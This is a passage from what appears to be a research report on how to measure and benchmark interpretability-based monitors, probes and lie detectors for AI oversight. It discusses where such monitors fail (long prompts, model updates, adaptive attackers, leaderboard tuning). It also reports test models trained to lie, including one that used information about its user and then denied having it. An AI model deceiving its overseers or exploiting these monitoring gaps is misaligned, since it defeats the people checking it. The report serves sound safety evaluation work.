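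The other track is closer to the work of an oversight tool, because it tests whether features represent a particular variable. When people add 17 and 25, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Suppose a researcher believes that certain features represent this carried one. While the model computes 17 + 25, she replaces the values of those features with their values from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If she is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such replacements that produce the predicted answer.

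Mueller and colleagues compared five ways of choosing what to replace, and the table below covers four of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions from examples of the correct result. Two other methods use a training procedure to pick the most useful SAE features or the most useful neurons (here, the individual numbers in an activation). The simplest method replaces the whole activation. The figures are averages over all layers.

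| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, Gemma-2-2B | 76% | 63% | 54% | 43% |
| Position of the right answer, Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 69% | 55% | 47% |
| A city's continent, Gemma-2-2B | 75% | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| A city's continent, Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 68% | 64% | 53% |
| The carried one, Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |

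SAE features did no better than raw neurons, and sometimes clearly worse, except that they occasionally came out a point ahead in the best single layer (for continents in Gemma-2-2B, 72% against 71%). DAS had an advantage because it was the only method that learned its directions from the variable being tested. The comparison between neurons and SAE features is fair, though, because both had the same help in choosing which ones to use. An SAE is supposed to separate concepts that neurons mix together, but doing so brought no benefit for these variables.

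The results for carrying are poor for every method, perhaps because the models don't add the way people do. Researchers have since improved on the other results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition in which four teams submitted ten methods. Teams found better circuits by combining several methods, and they found variables better than the original methods had by using non-linear maps of the activations. But some of the datasets are small. One multiple-choice task has only 50 questions in its private test set, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about six percentage points.

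### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared interpretability methods with the simple alternatives a developer would otherwise use. It tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text and whether it could steer a model, which means changing the model's activations so that it includes the concept in its answers.

The main dataset has 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each concept has 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and the hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. For a concept about riverbanks, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money.

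For steering, another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
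| ReFT-r1, trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

SAEs performed worse than simple methods on both tasks. For detection, much of the problem was the feature descriptions. A language model had written them, and the benchmark took its concepts from them, yet the feature whose description matched a concept detected it with an AUROC of only 0.695. Using labelled examples to choose the feature instead raised this to 0.917. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain part of the result. An operator who picks a "deception" feature from a public list would have the same problem.

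The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst methods for steering. A direction can therefore be useful for raising an alarm even if it is a poor way to change what the model does. Counting words also worked almost as well for detection as reading activations. Wu and colleagues say that word counting exploits statistical patterns in text written by language models, so the detection scores are weak evidence of how much activations would help on natural text.

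### The reply on behalf of SAEs

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underestimated SAEs. They labelled features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each forum, they looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in others. They dropped rare tags and features that barely affected the model's output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each match.

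With labels from several of the forums, SAEs steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA averaged 0.59 on that model, SAEs 0.17 and the difference of means 0.24. Prompting still did better. The gap between steering and prompting on the concept score mostly closed, so the improvement can't all come from the new labels being easier for the language model that judged the answers to recognise.

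The result shows that an SAE can steer well when it has a suitable feature and labelled data is available to find it. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches, so they tested only topics for which the SAE had a good feature. Someone who wants to steer or detect deception can't choose the concept to suit the SAE. The topics were probably easier as well, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the AxBench concepts. The reply covers only steering, so it doesn't change the detection results.

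### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

If a benchmark's scores are mostly noise, the top-scoring method may have won by chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) looks for this problem in SAEBench, which Chanin helped create. It examines six tests of general quality, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

He began by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Any difference between the runs is noise. If the five scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two SAEs tested once each must differ by more than

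$$t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before a researcher can conclude, with 95% confidence, that they really differ. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 deleted features, this came to 0.083, while the average score was only 0.094.

A test with little noise could still give the same wrong answer every time. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. He could then calculate each SAE's true quality by measuring how closely its features matched the known ones. A sound test should give better-matched SAEs higher scores. He could not check two of the tests this way because they need real text or a real language model.

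| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 | – |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.004 | Not testable |
| RAVEL, cause score only | 0.676 | 0.075 | Not testable |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | Not testable |
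| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 features deleted | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 500 features deleted | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 |

With 500 features deleted, spurious correlation removal tended to give better SAEs lower scores. It looked better with 10 deleted, but it still ranked an SAE with perfect features below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation had no correlation with quality when Chanin deleted 10 features. The correlation of 0.60 in the last row is less reassuring than it looks, because the correlation was even higher (0.71) for features too rare for the SAEs to have learned.

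RAVEL's final score is much steadier than its cause score. Since the final score is an average of cause and isolation, the isolation score must fall by almost as much as the cause score rises. A developer who cares about only one of these two scores can't rely on a steady average.

Chanin also tracked SAEs' scores during training, when they should rise. With 500 features deleted, the SCR and TPP scores both fell, as if training made the SAEs worse. He concludes that researchers should stop using these two tests. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five tests, including these two, so his finding weakens the case for that design.

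The remaining tests could distinguish very different SAEs but not similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. Of 34 scores, only seven differed between variants clearly more than chance would explain, and four of those measured reconstruction. The other three were two versions of sparse probing with 113 datasets and RAVEL's final score. On several of the remaining scores, a different variant was best in each of the three training runs.

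Chanin found sparse probing with 113 datasets the most reliable test overall, which he attributes to the larger number of datasets and more careful probe fitting. But he used only one language model to test how well scores tracked training and distinguished variants, and artificial data may lack what makes real features hard to find. He also cites a 2026 study in which SAEs with random features matched trained ones on sparse probing and automated interpretability, so even a repeatable score can be weak evidence of what an SAE has learned.

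### Interpretability scores for single features

Automated interpretability looks fairly steady in Chanin's audit, but he measured the average over many features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens to individual features. It scores features from SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B in batches of about 250, changing one part of the procedure at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the language model that writes the description, or the wording of the description.

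They tried four ways of scoring a description. Detection, in which a language model uses the description to predict which texts activate the feature, much as in SAEBench, was the most stable. But when they drew new examples from the same collection, only 18% of the variation in detection scores on Pythia-160M, and 7% on Apertus-8B, reflected lasting differences between features. Rewording the description mattered much less, with lasting differences explaining 82% of the variation on Pythia-160M and 93% on Apertus-8B.

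The ten best features in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than chance would predict, which for two random sets of ten out of 250 is less than one feature on average. The average score varied little. For detection on Pythia-160M, for example, it stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four text collections.

A researcher comparing whole SAEs may be able to tolerate this, but an operator builds a monitor from one or a few features. If the operator picks the features with the best interpretability scores, the choice is largely random. Averaging each feature's score over several draws would help.

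van der Ben and colleagues also found that the type of SAE explained at most 11% of the variation in scores, less than the choices in the procedure did together. They conclude that comparisons between papers may reflect differences in procedure. That seems right as a warning, although a small effect of SAE type doesn't by itself show that the scores are faulty. The SAEs they compared might simply be about equally interpretable.

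### Whether interpretability scores predict usefulness

Reliable scores would still be of little use to an operator if they were unrelated to how well a tool works. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE for interpretability with SAEBench and for steering with AxBench, then compared the two rankings.

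The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between interpretability score and steering performance was 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means that in a random pair of SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was clearest among the sparsest SAEs, and there was no clear relationship among the least sparse.

Many features have little effect when amplified, which could have hidden a stronger relationship between interpretability and steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues therefore selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. This more than doubled the average steering score on all three models, but the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08. At that level, the two scores rank about 54% of SAE pairs in the same order, which chance could explain. Once a developer has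 found features that steer well, an SAE's interpretability score is therefore almost no further help in predicting how well it steers.

Noise in the two scores would weaken any correlation, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger. The study also defines usefulness as steering, and AxBench shows that good detectors can be poor at steering, so the result may not hold for monitoring. Testing this would require comparing SAEBench scores with detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate.

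### Which requirements the suites cover

The table compares seven suites with the requirements in this report. It includes MAxBench, Duan's benchmark, and Liars' Bench because they cover things the larger suites leave out. MAxBench tests whether a representation covers the full range of a concept, and Duan's benchmark tests probes after model updates. The Liars' Bench row describes how Moustafa and colleagues used it.

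"Measured" means that a suite directly tests the property for the concepts it includes. "Partly" means that its scores give some evidence about the property but leave out something an operator needs. These ratings are judgements, and someone else might rate a few cells differently.

| Suite | Concept validity | Causal effect | Threshold behaviour | Coverage | Input shift | Model updates | Adversarial robustness |
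|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench | Partly | Measured | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| AxBench | Measured | Measured | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| MIB | Measured | Measured | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| RAVEL | Measured | Measured | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| MAxBench | Partly | Measured | Absent | Measured | Partly | Absent | Absent |
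| Duan's benchmark | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Measured | Absent |
| Liars' Bench | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent |

The first two columns are the fullest because most of the suites are designed to test those requirements. MIB and RAVEL check that an intervention on one variable leaves related ones alone, and AxBench includes hard negatives and a word-counting baseline. SAEBench gets only "partly" for concept validity because its probing test rewards features that predict a label, even if they are merely correlated with the concept. The spurious correlation removal test was meant to address this, but it is one of the tests that Chanin rejects. None of these results would carry over to deception, since the suites test concepts with clear labels, such as continents.

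No suite fully tests thresholds. AxBench comes closest because one version of its detection test has the concept in only about 1% of examples. But AxBench uses the threshold that gave the best F1 score, whereas an operator has to set one in advance to stay within a limit on false alarms. A rate of 1% is also 1,000 times the rate of ten harmful requests in a million. Duan reports true-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate, but not what happens if the operator keeps the old threshold after an update.

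MAxBench measures coverage only for everyday concepts. SAEBench's absorption test detects one cause of missed cases. Liars' Bench reports separate results for different kinds of lie, but it reports AUROC rather than the share of lies caught at a given threshold.

The "partly" entries for input shift mostly reflect tests of modest changes. RAVEL and MIB include new names or wordings in their tests, and AxBench adds hard negatives absent from the training data. MAxBench leaves out whole categories of a concept, and Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on simple lies before testing them on other kinds. None of these tests includes anything like the 900,000-token prompts on which Kramár and colleagues' averaging probes failed.

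The last column is empty because Karvonen and colleagues wanted tests that run automatically, finish within hours and give the same result every time. An attack by people who adapt to the tool meets none of these criteria. Participants in Anthropic's tests spent many hours on them, and a second group would have tried different things.

Under Gao's scheme, a good AxBench detection score could show that a model has an accessible representation of a concept. If the detector also clearly beat both word counts and a language model that reads the same text, the result could support the next level, restricted predictive value, at least on AxBench's synthetic data. No score from the seven suites could show that an alarm policy is valid, because none of them sets a threshold on separate harmless cases and then counts false alarms and misses on new cases.

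## Deciding which missing metrics to build first

Nobody can fill all these gaps at once, so developers and benchmark builders have to choose an order. Four questions about each missing metric help them choose:

1. If the tool did badly on this metric, would the claim about it fail even if every other score were good?
2. How often have studies found this failure?
3. Would another safeguard catch it?
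4. How much work would the measurement take?

### Turning the answers into a ranking

An assessor can write the first three answers as rough probabilities. Let $s$ be the chance that the failure would sink the claim, $p$ the chance that the tool has the failure, and $u$ the chance that nothing else would catch it. If these are independent, their product is the chance that the claim is wrong for this reason and nobody finds out. Dividing by the cost $c$, in person-weeks, gives the risk that each week of work removes, in percentage points:

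$$\text{priority} = 100 \times \frac{s \times p \times u}{c}$$

Values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are precise enough. The cost has to include collecting any missing data that the metric needs, so an assessor should recalculate the ranking whenever a new dataset becomes available.

The two rankings below are judgements made for this reference. The probabilities draw on the studies already described, but the costs are guesses, and another assessor could reasonably choose different numbers.

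### A production misuse monitor

Suppose an operator wants to claim that a probe catches the known kinds of harmful request while flagging at most 1% of harmless ones, but the developer has reported only an AUROC.

| Missing metric | $s$ | $p$ | $u$ | Weeks | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate on real traffic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 41 |
| True-positive rate for each attack family | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 | 36 |
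| Both rates on long prompts | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4 | 10 |
| Both rates after a model update | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Success rate of adaptive attackers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 8 | 5 |
| Accuracy of the labels | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Causal effect of the representation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The false-positive rate on real traffic comes first because detectors often exceed their limit and the test is quick. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on curated prompts and applied them to WildChat, a set of real users' prompts, the false-positive rate exceeded its limit in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. An operator would eventually notice the excess by counting alarms, but only after blocking many users, so $u$ is 0.5.

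Missed attacks are harder to notice because they raise no alarm, so $u$ is 0.9 for the second metric. This metric takes longer because the assessor needs the real traffic to set the threshold before counting misses. Large gaps between AUROC and detection rate are also common. Even without the SAA attacks, nine of Tehabsim and colleagues' 16 pairings of detector and model had an attack family with a high AUROC and a detection rate below 20%.

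Long prompts get $p = 0.5$ because whether the probe fails depends on how it combines tokens. Model updates get the same value because false alarms at least doubled in ten of Shire and Kim's 18 tests. Once the first two metrics exist, the operator can reuse their prompts to retest the probe after an update. Retesting then takes about one week instead of four, which raises its priority from 6 to about 23, so it comes next.

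Adaptive testing ranks low in the build order only because 300 hours of expert attacks take about eight weeks. A monitor that will face determined attackers still needs that test before release. The causal test matters little for a monitor, because an alarm only needs a reliable correlation.

Changing one input can change the order. Suppose the operator first runs the monitor so that it records alarms without blocking anyone. The operator would then notice excess false alarms before they did any harm, so $u$ for the first metric would fall to 0.1 and its priority to 8. The true-positive rate for each family would come first, followed by long prompts.

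### A deception detector in a safety case

The second ranking is for the earlier safety case, which relies on a detector to show that a model isn't deceiving its evaluators.

| Missing metric | $s$ | $p$ | $u$ | Weeks | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the labelled lies are lies | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 12 | 6 |
| True-positive rate for each kind of lie | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 14 | 5 |
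| Records showing that training didn't use the detector | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 | 4 |
| True-positive rate on the exact model version | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 14 | 3 |
| Success rate of a red team trying to evade it | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 20 | 2 |
| Causal effect of the representation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 16 | 1 |
| False-positive rate on evaluation transcripts | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to lie or hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be contradicting. If the models had only learned a reflex, or had come to believe what they said, they weren't lying, and a lie detector's hits and misses on them would be weak evidence of how well it works. Every other detection score uses the same labels and would have the same error, which is why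 $u$ is 0.9.

Better labels are possible but take work to produce. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers, and checked whether the beliefs affected other tasks. One model with the hidden belief that its user was a woman used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, then denied having any information about the user's gender.

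These labels have a limitation that may be impossible to remove. Showing that a model holds a belief it denies requires detecting the lie, so researchers can only build test models whose lies are detectable somewhere. Here the lies were detectable in the models' written reasoning, which partly explains why a language model that read the reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. The other three detectors had medians of 0.50 to 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 when the researchers prompted the original models to lie.

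The true-positive rate for each kind of lie comes second because it needs those labels. Once they exist, the remaining work takes about two weeks, and its priority rises from 5 to 36. There is good reason to expect failures on some kinds of lie. Anthropic fine-tuned open-weight models to recognise their own lies, using half of the lie types it had collected. Their AUROC was 0.95 on those types but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others.

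The false-positive rate comes last here, though it came first for the misuse monitor. A false alarm from that monitor blocks a user, while a false alarm here takes some of an investigator's time, and the investigators see every alarm. Labels have a higher priority here than they did for the misuse monitor, because a lie is much harder to label than a harmful request.

The ranking again depends on its inputs. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "strong hope", that lie detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, from a "weak hope", that they will be one useful auditing tool among many. Under the weak hope, a detector may only need to help investigators find bad behaviour, whatever the model believes. In that case, $s$ for the labels would fall to 0.1 and their priority would fall from 6 to below 1.

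If the developer had already found one case of a detector's scores leaking into training, $p$ for the training records would rise to 0.5 and their priority to 20, so the developer would check them first. Encouraging evidence would change the priorities less. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on varied lies and got good results on most of their test models, which might justify lowering $p$ for the second metric to 0.5. The labels would still come first, because they had to question their own labels when the probe failed.

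### Published proposals and where they disagree

Three papers from 2026 propose standards for interpretability in general, and they would put different things first.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. They ask how precisely a paper describes an action and how well it shows that the action helps. They object to "grading on a curve", or comparing interpretability methods only with one another, and ask for comparisons with ordinary alternatives such as prompting. For policy, they ask whether a method makes oversight practical, for instance by making it cheaper than pausing deployment.

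Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, are more concerned with whether an explanation is true. They say it must be falsifiable, meaning a targeted test could prove it wrong, and reproducible across runs and changes in the data. It must also predict what the model will do in new conditions. For example, suppose a neuron in a translation model fires on sentences about male doctors. If every doctor in the data is male, the neuron might represent "doctor" or "male", and only new sentences that separate the two can show which.

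They rate four families of methods against these three standards, and none meets all three. Probing is rated reproducible but gets only a "maybe" on the other two standards, and SAEs fail on reproducibility.

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes TRUST, a framework with five tiers that require progressively stronger evidence.

| Tier | What it asks for |
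|---|---|
| 1 | An accurate model, and explanations that are faithful to it and relevant to the task |
| 2 | Review by independent experts, ideally blinded and with some deliberately poor explanations mixed in |
| 3 | Stable explanations that mean the same thing to everyone who uses them |
| 4 | Tests on at least dozens of varied tasks |
| 5 | Real-world action based on the explanation, with a confirmed good result |

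The first tier already asks for worst-case error and separate results for important subgroups, much like a true-positive rate for each attack family.

The papers disagree mainly over whether an explanation has to be sound before anyone acts on it. Lee and colleagues call falsifiability and reproducibility necessary but not sufficient for action. Orgad and colleagues think a successful application is itself evidence that a finding is real. Sanchez and Yu make the practical test the last of their five tiers, but a method can pass it without fully passing the others. They rate one method "robust" on that test and only "partial" on the first four tiers. Barez and Lee co-wrote both of the first two papers, so those papers may differ mostly in emphasis.

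If a probe that blocks harmful requests beats a good text classifier on real traffic, it has much of what Orgad and colleagues want. Lee and colleagues would also want to know what the probe responds to, and it would do poorly on the second TRUST tier because a score alone gives an expert little to review. Orgad and colleagues' standard seems the most useful for a misuse monitor, but a safety case that explains why a model behaves as it does needs something closer to Lee and colleagues' standard.

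Neither ranking above includes the benefit of acting on an alarm, which Orgad and colleagues would want to test and which would also fall under the fifth TRUST tier. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, the monitors passed 61 of 75 checks based on five measures of detection and timing. But the evidence did not show that intervening was better overall than never intervening in any of the 15 combinations of monitor and test setting. Robots differ from chatbots, but an operator of either should measure the benefit of intervening once the error rates are acceptable.

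### Optimising for the test

One objection to required metrics is that developers will tune their tools to do well on them. Developers can do this without meaning to, by trying many versions and publishing the best. The random seeds in MTK's public release are a possible example. Tehabsim and colleagues compared the published seed for each of four models with about 50 alternatives. It had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. Seeds chosen without looking at the results would do this well less than once in a million tries, if the four rankings are independent. The researchers draw no conclusion about why the developers chose these seeds.

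A lie-detection contest in July 2026 shows how tuning works. EleutherAI (2026), a research group, led the public leaderboard for most of the month. It could submit a new detector every 30 minutes, and two of its researchers built about 290 versions. One of the two validation sets was so easy that a detector supplied by the organisers had an average AUROC of 0.96 on it. Near the top of the leaderboard, two detectors could differ by a few thousandths in score but behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of deception. All five linear probes that EleutherAI later tested gave lies lower scores than honest answers on at least one dataset.

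Keeping the final test secret can encourage developers to prioritise robustness. Under the contest's rules, set out in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams made the datasets, and the organisers ran every detector on data that contestants never saw. EleutherAI says this led it to value robustness over small leaderboard gains, and it assembled 28 datasets of its own to test for robustness.

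Keeping the test datasets hidden doesn't fix a poor metric, however. The contest ranked detectors by average AUROC, and *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports ten hidden datasets. A detector with a perfect score on nine of them and 0.13 on the tenth would average 0.91 and rank ahead of one that scored 0.90 on all ten. For a safety case, the second detector would probably be the better choice.

A hidden test can also reward the wrong skill. EleutherAI made 120 conversations in which a model replied, in identical words, that it didn't know the answer. In half of them, the model had answered the question correctly all five times it was asked separately. Three language models still told the two groups apart with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge to guess what the other model knew. A hidden dataset made the same way would reward this guessing too, and outsiders couldn't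 inspect it for the problem. Benchmark builders could therefore publish each hidden dataset once they retire it.

Gao limits tuning by developers by fixing the thresholds, running the test once and keeping the failures. Independent testers add a check that developers can't easily provide themselves. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated an earlier study that had reported a probe catching at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. They found an error in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the figure to 73.2%. The TRUST ratings need a similar check because Yu helped develop all four methods that she and Sanchez rated.

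None of these measures completely stops developers from optimising for the metrics. But without required metrics, developers can choose which figures to publish, and that is harder for an assessor to correct.

### A minimum report from existing data

Benchmark builders don't have to wait for better labels or expensive red-teaming to ask for more than an AUROC. If they keep the score for every test case, they can calculate most of the following without running a model again:

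1. **Monitor and threshold.** State the model version, the layer, the rule for combining scores, the threshold, and the number of independent harmless cases that set it. If there were too few for the false-alarm budget, report "no valid threshold" instead of a false-positive rate of zero.
2. **False alarms.** Give the false-positive rate on real users' prompts that played no part in setting the threshold, both overall and by kind. ToxicChat and WildChat already provide such prompts for chatbots. The breakdown can reveal a concentrated problem. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text monitor's rate at the 5% budget was 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks involving Slack, a workplace messaging service, though this came from only two false alarms.
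3. **Misses.** Give the true-positive rate for each kind of attack or lie at budgets of 1% and 5%, with the number of cases and a confidence interval. AUROC can appear alongside. Liars' Bench has 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven datasets, so its users could report these rates now.
4. **Baseline.** Give the same figures for a detector that reads only the text, with its threshold set in the same way.
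5. **Selection.** Give the range of results over several random seeds or reference sets, and say how many versions the developer tried on the benchmark.
6. **Labels.** Say who or what decided that each case was a target. For lies, include the evidence that the model believed something else.
7. **Untested conditions.** List model updates, long inputs and adaptive attacks, and write "unknown" beside any that nobody has tested.
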